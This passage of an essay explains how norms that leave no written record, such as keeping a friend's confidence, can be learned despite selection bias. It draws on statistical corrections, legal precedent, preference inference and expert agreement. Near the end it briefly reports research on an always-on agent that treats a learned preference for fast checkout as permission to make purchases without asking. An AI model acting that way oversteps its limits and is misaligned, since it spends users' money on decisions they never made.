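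With clicks and copied text, developers have to estimate the probabilities from the same data they want to correct. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* does this with records of which answers users copied. A copied answer is one that the user liked and was inclined to copy. If a user didn't copy an answer, they may have disliked it, or liked it but had no use for a copy. The method trains one model of what users like and another of when they act, and uses both to estimate how likely each explanation is. The paper proves that the result is unbiased if those estimates are right. The researchers tested the method on datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some ratings by a rule they chose, so the tests don't show how well it handles real users' reasons for not copying an answer.

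### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a correction for cases that differ in ways the analyst can't see. Suppose someone wants to know how the severity of an injury affects the damages a court would award, but only cases that reach trial produce an award. Let *Y* be the award, *X* the known facts that affect it, and *Z* the known facts that affect whether the case reaches trial:

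$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{trial if } Z\alpha + v > 0.$$

The analyst wants to estimate β, the effect of the known facts on awards. The terms ε and *v* stand for everything unmeasured. For example, a cruel remark by the defendant might make a jury more generous and the plaintiff less willing to settle. Awards at trial would then be higher than what juries would have awarded in similar cases that settled.

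If ε and *v* together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and *v* has a standard deviation of 1, the average award among tried cases is

$$E[Y \mid \text{trial}] = X\beta + c\,\lambda(Z\alpha), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},$$

where *c* is the covariance of ε and *v* (how strongly they move together), φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of it below *z*. The correction λ is about 0.2 for a case that had a 90 per cent chance of trial, 0.8 at 50 per cent and 2.1 at 5 per cent. A case that reached trial against the odds probably had something unusual about it, and λ estimates how much.

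The analyst first estimates each case's chance of trial, using all the cases, tried or not. The analyst then uses that chance to calculate λ for every tried case, and fits the awards to *X* and λ together. Without λ, the analyst would attribute some of the effect of selection to the injury.

This requires a list of the cases that did not reach trial, with some facts about each. Courts keep such lists for lawsuits, but nobody has a similar list of the secrets that friends kept.

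The method also usually requires a variable that affects whether a case is recorded but doesn't affect the outcome. Without one, the method depends entirely on the exact shape of λ, which an analyst can seldom justify. The interns on the Australian ward rounds are a promising example. They differed greatly in how much they recorded, but which intern took the notes presumably didn't change what the surgeon thought.

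The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters most when little of the data is observed. Winship and Mare report that, in a simpler version of the model, the bias from errors that do not follow a bell curve is minimal when the sample is 75 per cent complete, but substantial in almost all cases when less than half is observed. Fewer than 2 per cent of US federal civil cases had a trial, and the invented town's record covers 4.9 per cent of its decisions.

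Modelling selection can still be useful. Studies of students within particular colleges found that scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted graduation poorly, but the scores became a strong predictor once researchers modelled who applied, who got in and who enrolled. Other researchers compared estimates from closely related methods with the results of randomised experiments on job training. The corrected estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression, but they often still differed substantially from the experimental results and changed with the choice of variables. The samples were small, and Winship and Mare conclude only that the method is "no panacea".

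*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses differences between decision-makers instead of the bell curve. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss their trial, and the strict judge releases 50, of whom 7 do. The lenient judge's 30 extra releases led to 9 extra absences, a rate of 30 per cent.

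To apply that rate to all defendants, an analyst has to assume roughly that the defendants the judges disagree about are no riskier than defendants as a whole. If so, 14 of the 20 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have missed their trial if released. Chen, Li and Mao call such assumptions overly strong and also work out what can be concluded without them. In this example, the rate for all defendants is then between 16 per cent, if none of those 20 would have missed their trial, and 36 per cent, if all of them would have.

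### What a record shows without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski proposed starting from such limits. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he first works out what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time.

In the invented town, 951 of the 1,000 decisions left no record. If people broke the confidence in all 951, the true rate is 34 in 1,000, or 3.4 per cent. If they kept it in all of them, the rate is 985 in 1,000, or 98.5 per cent. More generally, if *m* is the share of cases missing and *r* the rate among recorded ones, the true rate lies in

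$$\big[\,r(1-m),\; r(1-m)+m\,\big].$$

This interval is always *m* wide, here 95.1 percentage points. It contains both the misleading 69 per cent and the true 97.5 per cent, so it is safe but almost useless for giving advice.

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Analysts usually assume that missing cases resemble recorded ones with the same visible features. This lets them calculate a single number, but the data can never refute the assumption because they contain no information about the missing outcomes.

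Weaker assumptions can still help a great deal. Suppose a small survey establishes that 950 of the decisions were routine and that people kept the confidence in at least 90 per cent of those. If we assume nothing about the 20 unrecorded contested cases, the true overall rate must be between 87 and 98.5 per cent. The survey removes most of the uncertainty even though it gives only a lower bound on the routine rate.

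In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) assume a limit on how much unseen reasons can affect selection. Recording can depend on visible features in any way, but among cases that look alike, a case's chance of being recorded can differ from the average by at most a factor of Γ. They then train a system to do as well as possible in the worst situation this limit allows.

In the town where kept secrets rarely leave a file, people kept the confidence in 5 of the 30 contested cases on record, or 17 per cent. With the limit at Γ = 2, the true share could be anywhere from 8 to 33 per cent, which excludes the real figure of 50 per cent. With Γ = 3, the range is 6 to 50 per cent, which just includes it. An analyst with only the record could not tell which value to use. Sahoo and colleagues report promising results from training on an online health survey with a low response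 rate and testing on a more representative telephone survey, but they had the second survey to check against.

Partial records can also narrow the range of possible answers. If only 1 per cent of customers give a rating on a five-point scale, the average across all customers could lie anywhere in an interval 3.96 points wide, out of a possible 4. A company may still have transcripts of its conversations with the customers who gave no rating. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used language models to assess each customer's satisfaction from such transcripts. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, these assessments made the intervals about 89 per cent narrower.

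The method assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion and known characteristics, the model's reading doesn't depend on whether they left a rating. The readings need not be accurate. The assumption could fail if, for example, customers who like to complain also write in a way that makes the model overestimate their anger. The method also needs a transcript, so it could help with chatbot users who leave no rating but not with an unrecorded conversation between two friends at dinner.

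### Why hard cases may be worth more

A learner may find out more about where a line falls from contested cases than from easy ones, even though contested cases have so far looked like a problem to correct.

Suppose that one threshold separates right from wrong, somewhere near the middle of a range of length 2, and that every recorded judgement is correct. If 20 cases fall at random over the whole range, the threshold must lie between the nearest case on its left and the nearest on its right. With *n* cases over a length *L*, the average distance between those two is about

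$$\frac{2L}{n+1},$$

which is 4/21, or 0.19. If the 20 cases all fall within a length of 0.2 around the threshold, the distance is 0.019. It would take 209 cases spread over the whole range to do as well.

Priest and Klein's model predicts roughly this pattern, with trials clustering around the legal standard. On this view, the thousands of uneventful hotel bookings missing from the law reports would have taught a learner almost nothing, since everyone already knew which side of that standard each booking fell on.

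The argument depends on there being only one dividing line. Suppose the range runs from trivial to very grave news about a friend. People may repeat trivial news and should keep serious news to themselves, and they disagree about where one becomes the other. But everyone agrees that they should tell someone when the friend's life is in danger, which is at the far end of the range. This exception covers a length of 0.2, a tenth of the range.

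The exception covers the 10 per cent of the range at the far end. Twenty cases spread over the range have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one example of it, while twenty packed around the disputed line will never include one. If situations arise evenly along the range, a learner with spread-out cases gets about 2 per cent of them wrong because it misplaces the disputed line. Packing the cases reduces that error to about 0.2 per cent, but the learner then gets every situation at the far end wrong, where a mistake could kill someone.

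Hard cases have other drawbacks. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) studies programs that choose which examples people should label. It points out that labels are often least reliable near the boundary between categories, as with a picture that could show a wolf or a dog. It also shows that when examples have many features, sampling near the boundary can work worse than sampling at random, even if every label is correct. This may apply to learning values, since most moral situations have more than one feature that matters.

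Contested cases are therefore most useful to a learner that has already learned what a norm generally requires. A language model may have learned much of this in earlier training, which would strengthen the argument for using contested cases. Someone would still have to check whether it has learned the exceptions.

### Correct rulings on hand-picked cases

Even correct judgements can mislead if somebody with an aim chooses the cases. Campaigners openly choose cases this way when they look for a lawsuit that will change the law for everyone. For example, they crafted *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case against racial segregation in American schools, to undermine the doctrine of "separate but equal" far beyond schools.

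*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) models this with a high court that decides every case by a consistent rule and lower courts that learn from its decisions. A litigator can influence which cases the high court hears, but not how it rules. In the simplest version, cases lie on a line and a lower court copies the ruling in the most similar earlier case.

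Suppose the line runs from 0 for a careful defendant to 1 for a very careless one, and the high court rules for the plaintiff at 0.5 or above. A litigator who wants to protect defendants brings one case at 0.45, which the plaintiff loses, and one at 0.95, which the plaintiff wins. Both rulings are correct, but the lower courts now rule for the plaintiff only above 0.7, the midpoint between the two cases. Plaintiffs between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore lose in the lower courts, although they would have won in the high court.

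A litigator can also gain by losing a case on purpose. Suppose the high court would side with plaintiffs in 95 per cent of cases but has not yet decided any, and lower courts side with every plaintiff by default. A litigator who wants the opposite of what the high court would decide in every case brings one of the other 5 per cent. The high court rules against the plaintiff, so the litigator loses that case, but lower courts then rule against every plaintiff. After a single honest decision, the share of cases that lower courts decide as the high court would falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent.

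Dutz and colleagues also consider cases with many features, where the lower court learns a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. If the litigator can bring any case, two are enough to produce exactly the desired boundary, provided that it tilts less than 90 degrees away from the high court's and that no earlier decision gets in the way. An earlier decision gets in the way if it falls where the litigator and the high court disagree, or exactly on the boundary the litigator wants. (The conditions are slightly different when the two boundaries are parallel.)

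Easy precedents therefore offer some protection. In the first example, if the high court had already ruled for a plaintiff at 0.6, the litigator could not have moved the switching point beyond 0.55. The threshold argument overlooks this use of routine cases. They add little to an honestly chosen sample, but they limit what someone can do with a dishonestly chosen one.

The model is very simple, and Dutz and colleagues don't claim that it describes American courts. The litigator knows how the high court will rule and has no opponents bringing cases of their own. The high court gives no reasons, whereas a real opinion on the case at 0.95 might explain that 0.6 would have been enough. A learner that used only outcomes would therefore be easier to mislead than one that read the opinions.

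### Options that nobody considered

A learner can also have an accurate record of what people chose but be wrong about what they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

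The mistake follows from the usual preference formula, extended here from two answers to any set of options *C*. The probability of choosing *c* is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}},$$

where θ stands for the person's values, *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*) is how good *c* is according to those values, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. If the shopper noticed only one packet, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever their values are, and the purchase reveals nothing about how they compare packets. If *C* contains two packets, the same purchase becomes evidence that they preferred one to the other.

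Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating people walking across grids that contained lava, with a learner inferring how much they minded lava and long walks. They varied how the learner's list of possible routes differed from the person's real options, and measured how much worse the learner did than one with the correct list. The median loss was zero in every condition, so a wrong list often did no harm. The effects of some kinds of error cancelled out on average.

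The exception was when the best route existed only on the learner's list and the person also had routes that the learner had not considered. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner's list contained all the person's real options plus some extra ones. A few very large losses accounted for much of the difference. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner compared this route with shorter and safer ones that the person could not take, and inferred that the person wanted lava and a long walk.

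Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming that a person had too many options rather than too few. This should make the worst errors rarer but won't always prevent them, since the robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still went wrong. They also suggest that a learner could ask the person about a choice that looks odd.

Rating datasets have an advantage because they usually keep the answers that the rater rejected. Medical charts may not list what else the doctor offered. If a woman accepts a third round of chemotherapy because nobody mentioned care at home, a system that treats home care as an option she declined will infer that she prefers to be in hospital.

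## Ways to recover what the record leaves out

Statistical corrections such as reweighting can only use recorded evidence. If a norm has left no record, researchers have to collect evidence of it themselves. Some of that evidence already exists in the way people keep their homes, and some will exist only if researchers watch people or ask them questions.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

Suppose Alice has been using a room with a vase in it for some time. She tells a robot to go to the door and doesn't mention the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the unbroken vase is evidence of what she wants. If Alice didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have done so by now.

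In an invented example, Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which knocks over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a route at random with equal probability, and the vase has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she always avoids breaking it, it certainly survives. An intact vase favours the explanation that she avoids breaking it by 1,024 to 1. But if neither route goes near the vase, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares about it.

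The full method considers every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

Here θ is the set of weights that Alice gives to features such as broken vases. The method finds the weights that make $s_0$ most likely and adds them to the reward from the robot's instructions.

Shah and colleagues tested this approach in small grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that only followed instructions, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that also avoided closing off future options.

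| Test | Instructions only | Avoid change | Avoid closing off options | Infer from the room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase near Alice's usual route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train moving around a track | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, which the instructions omit | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
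| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The robot that avoided change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The inference method failed on the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near that vase. It passed when the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, because it then included routes on which she could have hit the vase. In the battery test it behaved correctly but also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because one was missing from the room.

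The method needs a hand-written list of features, an accurate model of how the world works, and a rough estimate of how long Alice has been there. If that estimate is too high, the evidence about the vase looks stronger, but the method may infer that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't want apples. It also misses preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

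*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and simulated backwards from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a simulated robot balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. A simpler method, which just tried to keep the robot in states like the snapshot, couldn't do this but scored more than twice as high at running backwards. The snapshots came from trained programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on rooms that people have lived in.

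Real rooms are harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it. They also note that their model assumes only one person shapes a place, when usually many people do. A neighbour's cow in a Shasta County field would also be misleading, because the landowner may only be tolerating it.

Research on tidying robots uses arrangements made by real people. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 online workers each arranged six sets of objects in a simulated pantry, fridge or other storage space. The best program used a person's past arrangements and the objects already in place, and it matched that person's placement of new objects 59 per cent of the time. The other programs scored between 23 and 53 per cent. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because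 the same person may keep peanut butter on different shelves on different days.

Two other projects suggest ways to make wrong guesses less harmful. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that household rules are unwritten and develop over time, and that a robot may sometimes need to leave an object alone. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes a program that, before planning, puts the rule it has inferred into words, such as "wash fruit before eating". The user could then correct the rule.

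A kept secret is like the unbroken vase. If the mutual acquaintance still hasn't heard about the troubled marriage after a year, the friend has probably kept quiet. But this silence is evidence about the friend only if the friend had chances to tell, and a system could count those chances only by monitoring people's conversations.

### When experts nearly always agree

Some records include a decision but not what would have happened otherwise. At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports to investigate. Only when someone investigates does the county learn whether the child later had to be removed from home. A program trained on those outcomes therefore has no data on the kinds of calls that every worker would dismiss, and weighting the investigated calls cannot fill that gap.

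De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using the workers' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gave a call less than a 5 per cent chance of investigation, they recorded the missing outcome as "no removal". This barely changed the results on the county's real data, because workers dismissed few calls so predictably. The method clearly helped when they altered the data so that workers confidently dismissed many more calls.

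A later paper, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, dealt with a complication. Only one worker handles each call, and night-shift workers may get different calls from their colleagues. A confident prediction might therefore reflect one person's habits. The researchers estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and accepted only predictions that didn't depend heavily on one or a few people. The training label for case *i* then became

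$$Y_i^{A} = \begin{cases} D_i & \text{if experts appear to agree on such cases,} \\ Y_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D_i$ is the expert's decision and $Y_i$ the observed outcome.

They used this label even where outcomes were available, because removal from home is only one sign of risk, and some families need help without being separated. On 46,544 calls, the new label made the program better at identifying cases in which social workers later confirmed the report or offered services. The program predicted removals about as well as before.

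The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. A simulation tested what happens when this assumption fails. In it, 20 experts with biases against women chose which emergency patients to prioritise. The scores below are the chance that the program ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Bias among the simulated experts | Outcomes only | With expert agreement |
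| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method worked when prejudice was common but failed when every expert always acted on the same prejudice, because nobody can tell such a prejudice from knowledge using the data alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels greatly change how often the program selects each group, as happened in the last simulation. A large change may also be a correction, so someone who knows the field has to judge it.

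Routine decisions are the most useful for this method, because experts nearly always agree on them. Their agreement is direct evidence of what a profession accepts, but weaker evidence of what it *ought* to accept. For example, the eye doctors in *Helling v. Carey* followed local practice when they didn't test for glaucoma, so a program using this method would have learned not to test.

The method also leaves out decisions that depend on something missing from the file, such as the fear in a caller's voice, because the model cannot predict them confidently enough to fill them in.

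### Writing cases that nobody disputed

Researchers can also invent the missing cases and ask people to judge them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a process with four steps, which they tried out on requests for legal advice:

1. Collect "seed" questions that someone might ask an AI system. They gathered 33, many of them from a Reddit forum.
2. Ask experts what would affect the right kind of answer. Twenty legal experts, two of them students, discussed the seeds in six workshops.
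3. Have a language model vary each seed along the dimensions that the experts named.
4. Have members of the public rate possible answers and fix badly written cases.

One seed came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, whether any users were children, and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote three versions of the seed. In one, the advertisers collected no data; in another, they collected it separately; and in the third, they shared it with the company.

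The process could produce many routine cases, but Feng and colleagues didn't design it to. They looked for seeds in which values might conflict, and thought cases people don't care much about may make weak precedents. A developer who wanted routine norms would have to change both choices. They could, for example, start with a quarrel about repeating a friend's news and make the news gradually more trivial until nobody objected, then more serious until everyone agreed that somebody must be told. The resulting cases would include the life-threatening ones that a sample concentrated near the point of disagreement would miss.

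Invented cases also avoid exposing anyone's real secrets. However, they cannot cover a consideration that neither the experts nor the model proposes varying. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that judges rely more on values when a new case differs in important ways from precedent, and an AI system would similarly have to rely on its own judgement wherever the repository had a large gap.

In an early version of the paper, Feng and colleagues proposed the step involving the public but did not carry it out. The closest test of the general idea is *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), which compared past decisions with written rules as guides to new decisions. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to remove comments, and people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. For each new case, a program found similar past ones, and participants marked those that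 should count as precedents. The final decision followed the marked cases.

In four of the five groups, precedents led to significantly more accurate decisions than rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points. When language models did the same job, the gain was 21 to 33 points. This fits earlier research, cited by Chen and Zhang, which found that online communities often do not document the norms behind their moderation. But the method needs past decisions to retrieve, so it cannot help with a kind of case that no moderator has considered.

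### Sampling decisions at random

A random sample gives every decision a known chance of entering the record, whether or not anyone argued about it. Suppose a researcher picks 400 decisions at random from a large town with the same proportions as the invented one. The estimated share of kept confidences would be about 97.5 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, whereas the town's archive would give 69 per cent however large it grew.

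The sample would contain only about 20 contested decisions, too few to learn much from. A developer could take the proportions from the sample and the details of disputes from the archive, if the archive represents disputes fairly.

Insurers' files and New York's compulsory closing statements made something like this possible for lawsuits, because they covered cases that settled. No such files exist for everyday life, so researchers have to question people or watch them. Sending phone prompts at random times is fairly cheap, but people can report only what they notice, and they may skip the embarrassing parts. If people in the town answered 90 per cent of prompts about kept confidences and half of those about broken ones, the measured breach rate would be 1.4 per cent when the true rate was 2.5. That is a serious error, though much smaller than the error in the archive's figure of 31 per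 cent.

Observers can notice things that participants don't, but using them takes more work. In the Australian ward study, a senior clinician had to grade 1,775 points from 135 bedside conversations. Language models could now do much of that grading, and AI scribes already collect some of the recordings needed, though these capture only speech.

People may also behave better when they know someone is watching them. Researchers can hide what they are studying, as those in the American emergency departments did, but they may lose some of the most interesting participants, like the three doctors who withdrew their data.

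Legally requiring people to report a random sample of their decisions would reduce refusals, but they might pad their reports, as some clinicians pad their notes. An audit that affects nobody's pay or career would be safer.

Sampling people's conversations can itself violate a confidence. A researcher who recorded random dinners could hear what someone had said in private about their marriage. A less intrusive survey would ask people whether they had heard something private in the past week and whether they had passed it on, without asking what it was. This would measure how often people keep confidences but reveal little about when they think it is acceptable to break one.

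### Asking people for their reasons

The lawyers in the *Case Repositories* workshops could name considerations that a list of their choices would not have revealed, such as whether a game had young players. Like the participants in the collective constitution, they were probably better at listing what might vary than what they took for granted. Experts talking to each other have little reason to mention what they all know.

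A developer could estimate how much the experts leave out. Suppose a lawyer names five considerations, and a model that uses only those predicts 80 per cent of her choices in new cases. If she gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time when she sees a case again, random inconsistency cannot explain most of the model's errors. Either her list is incomplete, or the model combines the considerations differently than she does.

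People's general statements about what matters to them can also be a poor guide to a particular choice, as PRISM's ratings suggested. Chen and Zhang's experiment is more encouraging about narrow questions. Participants marked which past cases applied to a new case and also gave their own verdict on it. The four groups' significant improvements appeared only when the marked cases, rather than participants' own verdicts, determined the result. People seem to have known more about which cases were alike than they used when they decided for themselves.

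Explicit reasons can work well in a simple domain. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reduced people's preferences about household objects to four considerations: whether an object fits the space, is easy to reach, belongs with the things around it, and is where people would expect to find it. A planning program that used preferences derived from participants produced arrangements close to the participants' own. A similarly short list would be harder to find for social decisions, such as when a friend should keep quiet.

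Researchers can also have a language model suggest reasons for an expert's behaviour and then ask the expert to correct the suggestions. People may find it easier to reject a wrong explanation than to produce a right one. But they may accept a flattering explanation that isn't true, so researchers should still test the explanation against new decisions.

### Learning from everyday use of AI

People now give AI systems many small tasks that used to leave no record of how people wanted them done. If a model drafts a birthday speech that mentions a friend's marriage and the user deletes that sentence, the deletion is evidence of a norm that nobody would have written down. If the model leaves the marriage out, the user has nothing to delete and the record contains no sign of the norm, so this evidence comes mostly from models' mistakes.

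Studies of real conversations have so far revealed more about the models than about their users. The stress test of model specifications, for example, drew on values that Claude had expressed, and the study in which some users regretted sending messages Claude wrote looked mainly for potential harm. A developer could learn more about users' values by studying what they change in a draft and whether they are still happy with the result a week later.

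Agents that remember their users can collect this evidence over months, but they may apply it too widely. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can come to treat a preference for fast checkout, built up over many ordinary purchases, as permission to buy things without asking, even though the user never decided that. The robot in the battery test made a similar mistake when it concluded that Alice disliked batteries. In both cases, a system chose one of several rules that fit the same behaviour. An agent should therefore store where a preference came from and ask before using it for something riskier.

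Tests of unstated requirements can show where such evidence is most needed. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave models simulated phone tasks. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to forward a project's emails to a new supplier and expects it to remove the internal comments about pricing first. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of 205 scenarios.

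This doesn't mean that models miss half of what people leave unsaid, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. The models are also now out of date. The filter removed any requirement that every model missed, and a shared gap in the training data would be most likely to appear in those requirements. The requirements came from scenarios that language models drafted and people revised, so the test covers only norms that the models produced or the people added.

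### Norms that change when someone writes them down

Writing down a norm can change it, as when the Twenty-second Amendment made the two-term tradition stricter. Larry Brennan turned down the hay partly because he preferred to have his neighbour Frank Ellis in his debt. If a system had recorded that debt as six tons, both men would have found it harder to treat it as a favour. Similarly, friends who had to tell an AI system exactly which secrets they might share with a spouse could end up arguing, or settle on a stricter rule than they wanted.

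This is a good reason to keep what a system learns provisional and to let people depart from it, but a weaker reason to learn nothing. A model that hasn't learned a norm will still act, and millions of people use the same few models. If those models repeat private news in birthday speeches, people may confide in each other less. A model can also learn a norm without stating it as a rule, as good colleagues routinely do.

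Some gaps protect people, and filling them would do harm even if it made the record more accurate. Examples include the confidential appendix in the McKennitt case and consultations where patients ask for the scribe to be turned off. A developer who treated these gaps as missing data to recover would ignore the clearest evidence they contain, that the people involved wanted no record.

Some remedies intrude on privacy much more than others. Invented cases don't require anyone's secrets, and researchers can survey people about how often they keep secrets without asking what the secrets are. Recording conversations, or having an agent read years of messages, exposes people who never agreed to it, such as a friend whose marriage is in trouble. To learn how people handle confidences, developers should start with invented cases, even though these reveal less about what people actually do.
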